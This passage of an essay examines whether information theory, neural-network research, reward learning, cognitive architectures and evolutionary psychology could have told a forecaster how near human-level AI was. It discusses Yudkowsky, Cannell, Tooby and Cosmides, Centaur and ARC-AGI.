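The use of cross-entropy as a training loss does not show that information theory caused the advance. Minimising cross-entropy is the same as maximum likelihood, a statistical method that Ronald Fisher developed in the 1910s and 1920s, so an engineer who had never heard of Shannon could have chosen the same loss. Some people did start from compression. In 2006, Hutter launched a prize for compressing an extract of Wikipedia, because he thought that compressing human knowledge well requires intelligence. The early winners were ingenious compression programs that could not hold a conversation.

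Hutter's ideas influenced people who went on to build AI. Shane Legg, whose forecasts of human-level AI became well known, wrote his doctorate under Hutter and co-founded DeepMind in 2010. This shows that the theory motivated at least one important founder, but not that DeepMind's systems depended on it.

Yudkowsky has defended a more modest claim. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he told the science writer John Horgan that accurate beliefs require a process with "Bayesian structure buried somewhere inside it", even if the process never represents a probability. He compared asking whether the brain is a Bayesian algorithm to asking whether a Honda runs on a Carnot engine, the ideal heat engine of physics. Every car obeys the laws that the Carnot engine illustrates, although no car actually runs on one.

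The transformer experiments fit this claim well. But the history of engines suggests that a law every successful design must obey implies little about how soon such a design will appear. James Watt's steam engines were running decades before Sadi Carnot described the ideal engine in 1824. Engineers built useful machines without the theory, which later explained what limited them.

Probability and information theory did give AI a better goal than writing rules, and a way to measure progress towards it. Hanson's survey lacked a unit like bits per letter. In 1951, Shannon had people guess English text one letter at a time, and estimated that it contained roughly 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter. Chinchilla compressed Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size, which is about 0.66 bits per character. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the Wikipedia file includes formatting code, but they suggest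 that Chinchilla predicted text about as well as people do. It was still far from being able to do most people's jobs, so measuring how well a model predicts text doesn't show how close it is to human-level AI.

A forecaster in 2008 should have given almost no weight to the existence of the theory, because it had already existed in 1964, when human-level AI was certainly not near. The falling error rates in speech recognition and translation deserved more weight, because they showed that programs could learn from data some of the knowledge that Lenat's staff were entering by hand, although nobody yet knew how much programs could learn this way.

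## What cognitive science and neuroscience contributed

The speech and translation programs of the 1990s learned largely by counting sequences of words. Modern systems learn by adjusting the connections in a neural network, a method psychologists helped develop. Cognitive science studies the mind using psychology, linguistics and computing, while neuroscience studies the brain. If these sciences were producing parts of a general mind during the decades of slow progress, neural networks are the obvious candidate.

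Researchers disagree about how much neuroscience contributed to AI. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, argue that both deep learning (training networks with many layers) and learning from reward grew out of ideas from neuroscience, in which they include psychology. They all worked at DeepMind, whose founders hoped to learn from the brain. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, concludes that the brain only loosely inspired AI researchers and that ideas mostly passed from AI to brain science.

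### From the perceptron to backpropagation

In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of simplified nerve cells that could compute logical functions. In 1958, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt published a version that could learn, called the perceptron. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. The learning rule lowers the weights of the active inputs if the perceptron fires when it should not, and raises them if it fails to fire when it should.

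Rosenblatt based the perceptron on the ideas, taken from the study of the brain, that a nerve cell adds up incoming signals and that learning changes the strength of connections. But a single perceptron cannot learn to fire only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Each weight alone would have to exceed the threshold, and the threshold could not be below zero, because the perceptron must not fire when both inputs are off. The sum of the two weights would then exceed the threshold too, so the perceptron would fire when both inputs were on.

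A layer of "hidden" units between input and output removes this limit, provided someone finds the right weights for them. Rosenblatt's machines had an intermediate layer of feature detectors, but their designers fixed its connections by hand. People therefore had to decide in advance which features mattered, which was a small version of the difficulty Lenat later had with Cyc.

In the early 1980s, a group led by the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland revived neural networks under the name parallel distributed processing. They proposed that thought emerges from many simple units working at once, rather than from rules applied to symbols. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) showed how such a network could train its hidden units.

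Backpropagation works out how much each weight in a network contributed to the error. A simple example is a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output unit in a chain. The input is 1, the weight into the hidden unit is 0.5, and the weight from there to the output unit is 1. The hidden and output units each turn their total input x into an output of 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The correct output for the network is 1.

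1. Run the network forwards. The hidden unit receives 0.5 and puts out 0.622. The output unit receives 0.622 and puts out 0.651. The error, half the squared difference from the correct answer, is 0.061.
2. Find how the error depends on the output unit's total input. The error changes at a rate of 0.651 − 1 = −0.349 as the output rises, and the output rises at a rate of 0.651 × 0.349 = 0.227 as the total input rises. Multiplying the two gives −0.079.
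3. Find the effect of the second weight. The signal passing through it is 0.622, so the error changes at a rate of −0.079 × 0.622 = −0.049 as this weight rises.
4. Go back one layer. Multiply −0.079 by the connecting weight, 1, and by the hidden unit's own slope, 0.622 × 0.378 = 0.235. The result is −0.019, and because the input is 1, this is also the effect of the first weight.
5. Move each weight in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of 1, the weights become 0.519 and 1.049, and the network's answer improves from 0.651 to 0.659.

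Training repeats these steps many times on many examples. In a larger network, a hidden unit's total effect is the sum of its effects through every unit it feeds. A single backward pass finds the effect of every weight, whereas nudging the weights one at a time would take a separate run for each one.

In one experiment, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", the network had to output the relative. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 possible facts, it also got the remaining four right. One hidden unit had come to distinguish English people from Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The researchers had not supplied these concepts. Cyc's staff were writing down such concepts by hand in the same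 years.

Although cognitive scientists discovered backpropagation, it is hardly a finding about cognition. It applies the chain rule of calculus to a network, and the 1986 paper describes it as "not a plausible model of learning in brains". Paul Werbos had described the method in 1974, and David Parker and Yann LeCun found variants independently. The mathematics came from outside psychology, but psychology gave these cognitive scientists an important reason to want hidden units that learned, at a time when most AI researchers were building systems of logical rules.

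### Vision

In 1959 and 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Cells they called simple responded to a bar or edge at a particular angle and location. Complex cells responded to the same angle anywhere within a wider area, as if combining the signals of several simple cells.

Kunihiko Fukushima built this arrangement into a program, the neocognitron, in 1980. It alternated layers that detected features with layers that tolerated small shifts in position, so later layers responded to larger and more complicated shapes. In 1989, LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a related design, a convolutional network, to read handwritten digits from American mail. Much larger convolutional networks came to dominate image recognition after one won a major contest in 2012.

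A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image. A 5-by-5-pixel filter fits into a 16-by-16 image in 144 positions. If each position had its own weights, the network would need to learn 3,600 of them. Sharing one set across all positions cuts this to 25, and a filter that learns to detect a stroke in one corner can detect it everywhere else.

As Gershman points out, the cells Hubel and Wiesel studied in the cat's brain varied in the shape and size of the area they responded to, and in 1974 the two men reported that these areas grow larger away from the centre of gaze. Identical filters therefore contradicted the biology from the start, but they made the networks practical to train. Engineers also left out much of what Hubel and Wiesel had found, such as cells' preference for one eye or for movement.

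Hassabis and colleagues emphasise the ideas from neuroscience that engineers kept. Like the visual cortex, modern convolutional networks process an image in a hierarchy of layers, and many pool the responses of neighbouring units. They also argue that few of the vast range of possible designs for an intelligent machine would work, so even a rough hint from the brain, the one known example, is valuable. This argument is good when applied to vision. Fukushima did not need an accurate theory of the cortex to benefit from knowing that stacked layers of local detectors can recognise objects. However, this knowledge gave little guidance on how to build a machine that could plan or hold a conversation.

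### Learning from reward

Psychologists who study conditioning ask how an animal comes to expect food after a signal such as a bell. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 that animals learn from surprise. In the simplest case, the rule is

V ← V + α(r − V),

where V is the expected reward, r is the reward that arrives, and α is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a reward of 1, the expectation rises from 0 to 0.20, then 0.36, then 0.49. Each meal closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so the animal learns less as the food becomes less surprising.

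When several signals occur together, the rule adds up the reward that each one predicts and compares the total with the actual reward. This explains an effect called blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and a tone then accompanies the light, the rat learns little about the tone because it already expects the food.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats each trial as a single event, so it fails to explain some learning from chains of signals. Suppose an animal has learned to expect food after a bell, and an experimenter then plays the bell after a light but gives no food. Animals start to respond to the light, though food has never followed it. The rule predicts no such response because the reward on those trials is zero.

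Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who worked on both animal learning and machines, found a way to handle this. In temporal-difference learning, which Sutton set out fully in 1988, a prediction learns from the next prediction as well as from the reward:

V(now) ← V(now) + α[r + γV(next) − V(now)].

The discount γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the bell has an expected value of 1, the light starts at 0, α is 0.2 and γ is 1, then pairing the light with the bell once, without food, raises the light's value to 0.2. The bell's value falls to 0.8 because the expected food didn't arrive.

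Temporal-difference learning lets a game-playing program learn from every move, without waiting to find out who won. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program combined this method with a neural network trained by backpropagation and reached expert level in the early 1990s, a result that anyone looking for progress outside symbolic AI could have seen.

Hassabis and colleagues describe the development of temporal-difference learning as "inextricably intertwined" with research on conditioning, and single out the problem of chained signals. Gershman compares Sutton and Barto's 1981 paper on conditioning with a chapter they published in 1990. Both relied on largely the same experiments, but only the chapter contained temporal-difference learning. In between, Sutton and Barto had worked out the structure of the problem a learner faces, and Gershman credits that work with the advance.

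His comparison shows that the animal data were not enough, but Sutton and Barto may still have needed them, because the experiments gave them a clear example of a learner doing something their earlier model could not explain. Ideas related to the rule also existed outside psychology. Arthur Samuel's draughts program of the 1950s already adjusted its evaluation of one position towards its evaluation of a later one, and engineers had methods from control theory for planning over many steps.

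The link to neuroscience came later, in 1997, when Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that temporal-difference learning could account for recordings from dopamine cells in monkeys. The cells fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a signal reliably predicted the juice, they fired at the signal and no longer at the juice. If the juice then didn't come, their firing dropped at the time it had been due. These responses match the positive, zero and negative prediction errors in temporal-difference learning.

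The algorithm was already nine years old by then, so the dopamine results gave engineers a reason to keep working on it, not a missing part. A method that brains appear to use is more likely to extend to hard problems, and Hassabis and colleagues call this kind of support validation. They also credit theories of memory with inspiring experience replay, in which DeepMind's Atari-playing program stored past moves and learned from them again. But Long-Ji Lin had used experience replay in 1992, before the 1995 theory they cite.

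### Theories of the whole mind

Backpropagation and temporal-difference learning are narrow rules. Other researchers attempted something much closer to a design for a mind, but their work contributed less to the leading AI systems.

Allen Newell, one of the inventors of the General Problem Solver, began developing Soar with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom in the early 1980s. Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and processes meant to underlie all thinking. It uses rules to propose actions. When the rules don't determine which action to take, Soar treats the choice as a new problem, solves it by search, and stores the result as a rule so it doesn't have to repeat the search. Soar programs flew simulated aircraft in American military exercises in the 1990s.

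John Anderson's ACT-R also combines rules with memory, but it makes more detailed predictions about people. For example, each past use of a fact adds t^(−0.5) to a sum that determines how easily the fact comes to mind, where t is the number of seconds since that use. A use four seconds ago adds 0.5 and one a hundred seconds ago adds 0.1. Anderson's group used this family of theories to build mathematics tutoring software for schools.

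These programs could learn, but mostly within a set of symbols that a person had chosen. Neither had a way to acquire the everyday knowledge that Cyc's staff were typing in. Their defenders can fairly reply that ACT-R was meant to explain human memory and response times, so its absence from commercial AI does not count against it. Soar's design also resembles that of many current AI agents, which combine a language model with a long-term memory, tools and a loop that selects the next action. In 2023, researchers at Princeton proposed organising such agents along the lines of cognitive architectures. But the knowledge and most of the judgement in these agents come from the trained network.

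Bayesian models of thought address learning more directly. Joshua Tenenbaum, Charles Kemp, Thomas Griffiths and Noah Goodman argued in *Science* in 2011 that people learn so much from a few examples because they bring structured expectations to them. Suppose someone sees the numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64, drawn at random from an unknown set of whole numbers up to 100. The set might be the 50 even numbers or the six powers of two from 2 to 64. Each example is 50/6 times as probable if the set is the powers of two, so the four examples together favour that set by about 4,800 to 1, not counting how plausible each set seemed beforehand.

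A hierarchical model also learns what kinds of sets to expect. After opening several bags of marbles and finding a single colour in each, a person needs only one marble from a new bag to guess the colour of the rest. In 2015, Tenenbaum and two colleagues used related ideas in a program that learned new handwritten characters from one example each, and it made slightly fewer errors than people.

But researchers had to specify the possible hypotheses, and searching through them took more computation as their number grew. The program that learned characters started with a detailed account of how pens make strokes. Extending this approach to everyday knowledge would have brought back both of symbolic AI's old problems, the need to write content by hand and the combinatorial explosion.

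The defenders' best reply is that people acquire language from several orders of magnitude less data than language models need, as Kodner, Payne and Heinz note in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023). A child may hear something like 100 million words by the early teens, while Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, roughly 150,000 times as many. Language models clearly have not explained how children learn. But a forecaster needs to know whether machines can reach human-level ability at all, and an inefficient method is enough for that if it works.

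### Predicting people with a language model

In 1990, Newell called for "unified theories of cognition" to replace separate models of memory, choice and learning. Binz, Akata and colleagues pursued that goal with a language model in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They created Centaur by further training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on written descriptions of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than ten million choices. This added 0.15% to the model's parameters and took about five days on a single processor.

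The table gives each model's average log loss in predicting people's choices, using natural logarithms instead of base 2. Lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama 3.1 | Specialised cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choosing among three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
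| Logical reasoning, absent from the extra training | 1.65 | 1.92 | none tested |

In the first row, Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Llama, without Centaur's extra training, reached 56%. Psychologists had designed each specialised model for a particular kind of experiment, whereas Meta had trained Llama mainly to predict text.

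Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that this comparison puts the cognitive models at a disadvantage. Researchers usually fit such models to an individual and then predict that person's later choices, but here the models had to predict the choices of people whose data had not been used to fit them. Namazova and colleagues mainly object that predicting the next choice is easier than behaving like a person. Someone who chooses between two slot machines will mostly stay with the better one, so a model that always repeats the last choice predicts well. But when that model plays by itself, it never switches, even if the other machine becomes better.

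They ran this test on Centaur. One machine paid out 80% of the time for fifty rounds and 20% afterwards, while the other did the reverse. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the first machine to the end. Llama without the extra training adapted more convincingly. They compared the models with a simulated Rescorla-Wagner learner rather than with people, which makes the result less direct. But in a second task, which did have human data, people explored more when they had more rounds left and Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored much like people in that task, so the two groups disagree about how Centaur behaves as well as what its behaviour means.

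Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions given to Centaur for four tasks with an order to press J every time. A model that followed the order would have predicted people's choices badly. Centaur did not follow it and still outperformed the cognitive models on all four tasks. On two of them, it did so even when given only the sequence of past choices. It performed best with the original text, so it made some use of the task text, but much of its advantage can come from patterns in people's earlier choices. The philosopher Chris Burr told Live Science, in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, that four tasks were too few to refute the broader programme but enough to shift the burden of proof.

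Other critics object that even perfect predictions would not explain anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanisms of thought, so it cannot become a theory of cognition. O'Grady (2025), reporting for *Science*, describes critics who found that Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman speed. It is therefore unlikely to show why human memory and speed are limited.

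Binz and colleagues give one example of Centaur helping to explain behavior. People in an experiment chose between two products using ratings from four experts of different reliability. A language model proposed a simple rule for how they chose. The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur predicted but the rule did not, and revised the rule until it fitted about as well as Centaur. The final version was short enough for a person to read and test. This is a modest success, but here AI helped psychology. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) recommends extending the practice to neuroscience by altering AI models in ways that researchers cannot alter brains.

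### Learning rules without a theory of intelligence

Cognitive science and neuroscience gave AI a few useful learning rules and design hints, but not an understanding of general intelligence. Wang, who wanted such an understanding, complained in 2006 that mainstream cognitive science gave AI too little help because it studied the human mind without separating what was general from what was peculiar to humans. Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson later repeated the complaint in *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?* They wanted principles that any intelligent system should follow, with reasons for them, but found descriptions of what people do.

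They were right that the theory was missing, but they overestimated how much engineers needed it. They also wrote that a fixed, repeatable learning procedure could never produce the continuous, expanding learning seen in people. Language models are trained by such a procedure and have acquired a very wide range of abilities. The objection still has some force, since most of these models' weights stop changing once training ends, while people go on learning.

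These contributions support the prerequisites argument better than probability theory does, because their dates fit the argument. The neocognitron, backpropagation, temporal-difference learning and the first convolutional network trained by backpropagation all appeared between 1980 and 1989, while expert systems boomed and collapsed and Cyc was getting started. Anyone who judged the field only by its symbolic programs would have missed all four.

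It is much less clear that anyone could have used this work to predict an early date for human-level AI. In 2008, cognitive science included Soar, ACT-R and Bayesian models as well as neural networks, and it became clear only later that the networks mattered most. Even a forecaster who favoured them would have had to explain why backpropagation, which had been public for 22 years and widely used, had not produced anything like a general mind. Either the networks still lacked important ideas, or they lacked something that no theory of the mind could supply, such as enough examples and fast enough computers.

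## Evolutionary psychology and the idea of a mind made of specialised parts

The psychologists who revived neural networks in the 1980s hoped that one learning procedure could account for much of human thought. Evolutionary psychologists, who study the mind as a product of natural selection, instead thought that people are flexible because they start life with a great many specialised mechanisms. Yudkowsky adopted this view and used it in 2002 to explain why AI had failed. It is also the best support for one premise of the prerequisites argument, that a general mind needs many different parts.

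### Why an all-purpose mind would be a weak one

In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) argued for evolved modularity, the thesis that the mind consists of many specialised mechanisms, each shaped by natural selection. They opposed the view, common in the social sciences, that people start with a few drives and a general ability to learn, and that culture supplies the rest.

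Part of their case rests on the combinatorial explosion, an old problem in AI. A person who can do any one of 100 things each minute has a trillion possible sequences of action after six minutes, and most long sequences would be fatal. An animal therefore needs something that rules out nearly all of them in advance. A frog has a bug detector in its retina, which can be simple because insects share features that objects in general do not. A method that has to cover a wider range of problems can build in fewer assumptions, because those problems have less in common.

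Tooby and Cosmides also argued that an all-purpose learner could not tell success from failure. Judging distance well and choosing food well have nothing in common except that both help an animal to reproduce, and no animal can observe that effect in time to learn from it. For example, people who grow up in the same household rarely find each other attractive. Natural selection could produce this aversion because the children of close relatives did worse over thousands of generations, but a single person could hardly learn that pattern from experience.

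Evolutionary psychologists also took AI research as evidence that the mind is made of specialised parts. Programs could not move a few blocks around until researchers had built in a lot of knowledge about space and objects. On this view, a mind becomes both powerful and broad by adding more specialised mechanisms, for faces, tools, grammar, friendship and so on. These mechanisms also make general-purpose learning work better, because they first pick out what matters in a situation.

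This is a good diagnosis of what went wrong with the General Problem Solver, but much less good as advice to engineers. Tooby and Cosmides argued that a mind with specialised mechanisms can do anything an all-purpose mind can do, and more. They did not account for the work of building the mechanisms, which natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to do and Lenat's staff had to do in person-years. A learner might also start with a few weak assumptions and get the specialised knowledge from data. Tooby and Cosmides considered this possibility and dismissed it, listing the neural networks of the 1980s with telephone switching and holograms among the technologies that had briefly revived hopes for an all-purpose learner.

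### Catching cheats with four cards

The experiment most often cited as evidence for evolved modularity uses a logic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Participants must work out which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

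The answer is D and 7. A D with a number other than 3 behind it would break the rule, and so would a 7 with a D behind it. Most people choose D and 3, but the 3 cannot break the rule whatever is on its back. According to *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking*, typically around 10% of people get the standard version right.

In another version of the task, the cards represent four people in a bar and show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". The rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Most people see that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same as before. *Reason and less* gives success rates of roughly 6% for an arbitrary rule and 80% for a social rule like this one.

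Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, used unfamiliar rules to test whether people do better simply because they know about drinking ages. In one story, men in an invented tribe may eat cassava root, a prized aphrodisiac, only if they have a tattoo marking them as married. About three-quarters of her subjects picked the cards that could expose a cheat. When the story instead presented an equally strange rule as a fact about the tribe, only about a fifth answered correctly. When she swapped the two halves of the permission rule, so that looking for cheats gave the logically wrong answer, most people still looked for cheats. She concluded that people have an evolved mechanism for detecting those who take a benefit without meeting its conditions.

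The main objection is that the two versions differ in more than cheating. "If D, then 3" is a claim that may be false, whereas the drinking rule states what people must do. In *A cheater-detection module?*, the anthropologist Scott Atran points out that people generally solve the task with "must" rules and fail with descriptive ones, so success with a "must" rule need not involve a special mechanism for detecting cheats. Sperber and Girotto, in *Does the selection task detect cheater-detection?*, doubt that the task is a suitable test, because people's choices depend so much on how they understand the rule. Defenders of the cheating explanation replied with experiments that kept a "must" rule but made violations accidental or of no benefit to the violator. In those cases, people mostly stopped looking for violations.

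That reply is fairly strong against the idea that all "must" rules work alike. It does not show that the skill is innate, since everyone grows up among people who enforce rules and complain about cheats. A machine that learned everything it knows would be a useful comparison. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) tested people and five language models on new card problems, written so that the models could not have memorised the answers. People and models both did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, though for two of the models the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The large models generally beat the people, but people do poorly on these problems. In an earlier study, even academic mathematicians solved fewer than half of the arbitrary ones.

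Nobody had built a cheater detector into these models, so a learner can pick up the advantage for realistic rules from data. But the data came from people, and if people do have an evolved mechanism for spotting cheats, their writing will reflect it. The comparison therefore weakens the experiment as evidence for evolved modules, but it doesn't show that people lack them.

### Yudkowsky's five levels

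Yudkowsky built his theory of AI on Tooby and Cosmides's work. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002, printed as a chapter in 2007), he blamed the failures of AI on "physics envy". He argued that AI researchers had looked for a single essence of intelligence, as physicists look for a simple law beneath complicated events. In each project, researchers picked one feature of the mind, such as logic or parallel processing, and expected everything else to follow. When it didn't, the field dropped the idea and tried another. Yudkowsky's example was EURISKO, a program by Lenat that modified its own heuristics. He thought its results were unprecedented, yet hardly anyone reused its design, apparently not even Lenat when he built Cyc.

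In Yudkowsky's view, intelligence comes from many subsystems that depend on each other, as organs do. The heart is not an organ for chasing prey, but an animal without one couldn't chase prey at all. This view underlies the multiplying parts of the prerequisites argument. Yudkowsky added that engineers might assemble all the subsystems faster than natural selection did, because a designer can add several parts at once even if each is useless alone. He expected a successful project to start with crude versions of all the necessary subsystems and improve them from there.

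His theory arranges the mind in five levels, each built on the one below:

1. **Code**, which corresponds to neurons in people.
2. **Sensory modalities**, such as vision, which extract simple features and then more complicated ones. Run in reverse, they produce mental images.
3. **Concepts**, which the mind abstracts from experience, stores and reuses.
4. **Thoughts**, which are temporary combinations of concepts, like sentences, that create or change a mental image.
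5. **Deliberation**, which is a sequence of thoughts that explains, predicts, plans or designs something.

Yudkowsky illustrated this by asking readers to picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a glass pyramid with rounded edges. To do this, his mind had to take the shape from "triangular", fit a flat shape to a solid object, and smooth the edges because sharp glass is dangerous, all in less than a second. If a symbolic program stores "light bulb" as a bare symbol linked to other bare symbols, the symbol itself contains nothing the program could use to build such an image.

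Yudkowsky thought the most damaging mistake in AI was to imitate a high level of the mind while leaving out the levels beneath it. Researchers who did not know how addition works, for example, might try to build an expert system for it by typing in facts, such as that two and two make four or that twenty-one and sixteen make thirty-seven. To cover every pair of 32-bit numbers, they would need 2^64 entries, about eighteen billion billion. Some might start public projects to collect facts about addition, and others might say that computers are still too slow. A simple circuit that adds binary digits would make all this unnecessary. In the same way, he argued, a mind that can picture a journey from A through B to C does not need a stored rule to know that the traveller has been at B.

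Another mistake was to hand-code knowledge that a system should learn for itself. People evolved a visual system but no innate knowledge of butterflies, which they learn about by seeing them. Hand-coded concepts would be less detailed than learned ones and harder for the machine to change.

### What the theory ruled out

The theory clearly implied that Cyc would fail, because Cyc had neither senses nor concepts learned from experience, and that intelligence without any senses was a bad approach. Yudkowsky was less harsh about neural networks. He wrote that, with enough computing power, engineers could train them on any problem that allows gradual improvement. But he added that "genericity is not the same as generality", and he saw them as useful tools for the early stages of a larger system. He mocked the old boast that neural networks had the brain's parallel architecture, saying that the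 comparison should have been with an earthworm's brain. He recommended nearly the opposite of a single network with a single training goal.

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, but language models are strong evidence against other parts of the theory. He argued that if someone gave every symbol in a semantic network (a web of linked symbols) a random new name, nobody could work out whether G0025 had meant "hamburger" or "chair". A language model starts in much the same position, because it receives each piece of a word as an arbitrary number, and the early models received no pictures or sounds. They still learned from a very large amount of text that people eat hamburgers and sit on chairs. The relations between words contain far more information about the world than Yudkowsky expected.

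Some of his ideas hold up better. A language model represents a word as a long list of numbers rather than a bare symbol, and the list changes with the context and combines with the lists for other words. That is closer to his idea of a concept than to anything in Cyc. He was also right that machines should learn their concepts, but training produced these structures without anyone having to design a level for concepts or a level for thoughts.

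The chapter gave little support to an early date for human-level AI. It advised readers to assume that the problem is always harder and deeper than it looks. A reader in 2007 who accepted the theory would have thought that human-level AI required five levels with many subsystems in them, and would have known of no project that had most of them working.

### The case for one general learner

Jacob Cannell argued in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a 2015 post on the blog LessWrong, that Yudkowsky had picked the wrong theory of the brain. In Cannell's view, people learn nearly all of their important mental skills. They are born with a learning method, a system of rewards, a rough layout of the brain and a small stock of simple circuits.

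Cannell's most striking evidence came from experiments on newborn ferrets, published in *Nature* in 2000. Jitendra Sharma and colleagues rerouted nerve fibres from the ferrets' eyes so that visual signals reached the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That area developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the animals could use it to see. Cannell granted that they saw less well than normal ferrets, but suggested that the crude surgery might be why. He also cited blind people who find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. Brain scans show that they process the echoes largely in cortex that sighted people use for vision.

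He also argued from the size of the genome. The human genome has about three billion letters, each carrying at most two bits, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections, or more than 16,000 for each bit, so genes cannot list the connections one by one. This is correct, but the genome still has ample capacity to specify modules. One per cent of it is 7.5 megabytes, which is enough for a large computer program.

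A commenter objected that particular brain regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and that damage to one of them can cause a specific problem, such as an inability to recognise faces. Cannell replied that this would also happen if people had learned those skills, since damage to hardware damages whatever software is on it. He called the rewiring evidence "decisive" against evolved modules in the cortex.

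That claim is too strong. The ferret experiment shows that genes do not fix in detail what a patch of cortex will do. But the signals still came from a normal eye, and one sense took over cortex normally used by another. The experiment did not test jealousy, fear or parental love, which were central to Tooby and Cosmides's case. Cannell himself accepted that rewards are partly innate. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how people acquire knowledge and skills, which is also the question that matters most for building AI.

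Cannell concluded that in AI, data matter far more than design. The same general learner becomes a visual system if trained on images and a speech recogniser if trained on speech. He thought general AI could be surprisingly close. This was a good forecast for 2015, two years before the transformer, though he expected successful designs to resemble the brain much more than they do. He also wanted to educate AI systems in simulated worlds, whereas the systems that came next learned mostly from written text.

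### Tooby's iron law

In the same year, Tooby (2015) restated the opposite view for a general audience in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*. He proposed that any program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others. He concluded that there could be no master algorithm for general intelligence, and that adding more transistors or artificial neurons would not produce it. In his account, evolution built human intelligence by bundling "idiot savants", programs that are each brilliant in a narrow area, and the hard part was knowing which to trust in which situation and getting them to exchange information. He encouraged engineers to build many new specialised programs and connect them.

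David Wolpert proved that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all logically possible problems, which supports a version of the law. But nobody needs a machine that can handle all of those problems. The ones people care about have a lot in common, such as objects that stay put, causes that come before effects, and the same grammar in millions of books. A method that exploits these regularities can be good at many things. Since 2015, engineers have built single networks that translate, write software and solve physics problems, largely by making them bigger and training them on more data, an approach that Tooby said could not work.

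Language models also weaken the 1992 argument that no single measure of success works across domains. Error in predicting the next word is such a measure, and it applies equally to a recipe, a proof and a quarrel between friends. But it does not specify what goals a machine should have. Companies train a text predictor further on human ratings and other rewards to turn it into a helpful assistant. So Tooby and Cosmides still have a point about motives, which have to come from another source.

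Specialised parts have also proved useful in the many large models built as a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains a set of small networks and a router sends each piece of text to only a few of them. In 1992, Tooby and Cosmides cited an early modular network, by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto, as evidence that neural networks need specialised structure. They were right that it helps. But the division of labour among the experts comes from training, not from engineers' decisions, and it often looks nothing like a list of human faculties. When the French company Mistral examined one of its models in 2024, it found no clear division of the experts by subject.

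### Puzzles that need only basic knowledge

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) gave engineers a more specific list of what machines lacked. Infants expect objects to persist, to move along continuous paths and not to pass through each other, and they expect people to have goals. Lake and colleagues called this knowledge "start-up software" and took no firm position on whether it is innate or learned very early. They added that people build new concepts out of old ones and look for causes. One example was the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo while hopping between ice floes. After about 924 hours of play, DeepMind's program did less than a tenth as well as a professional games tester who had practised for about two hours.

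François Chollet, then at Google, designed a test in 2019 that assumes little more than this starting knowledge. Each puzzle in his collection, now called ARC-AGI, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to move every shape until it hits a wall, or to keep only the largest shape. A solver needs to understand objects, counting, simple geometry and the idea of a goal, but doesn't need language or facts from school.

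A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025. That May, *ARC-AGI-2*, by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, reported that the best AI systems tested scored 3.0%, although each puzzle had been solved by at least two people within two attempts. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a score of 92.5%. Someone who had concluded in May 2025 that machines would go on lacking an infant's basic knowledge for a long time would have had to change their mind within fourteen months.

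The models had a great deal of human help, so this does not refute the idea of built-in modules. They had trained on trillions of words, in which people constantly describe objects, count things and explain what others are trying to do. Developers could also train them on a thousand public puzzles and make more of the same kind. The test puzzles are different, so a model cannot look up the answers, but it has had preparation that an infant has not. If people have innate knowledge of objects, the models may have learned it from this human-made material.

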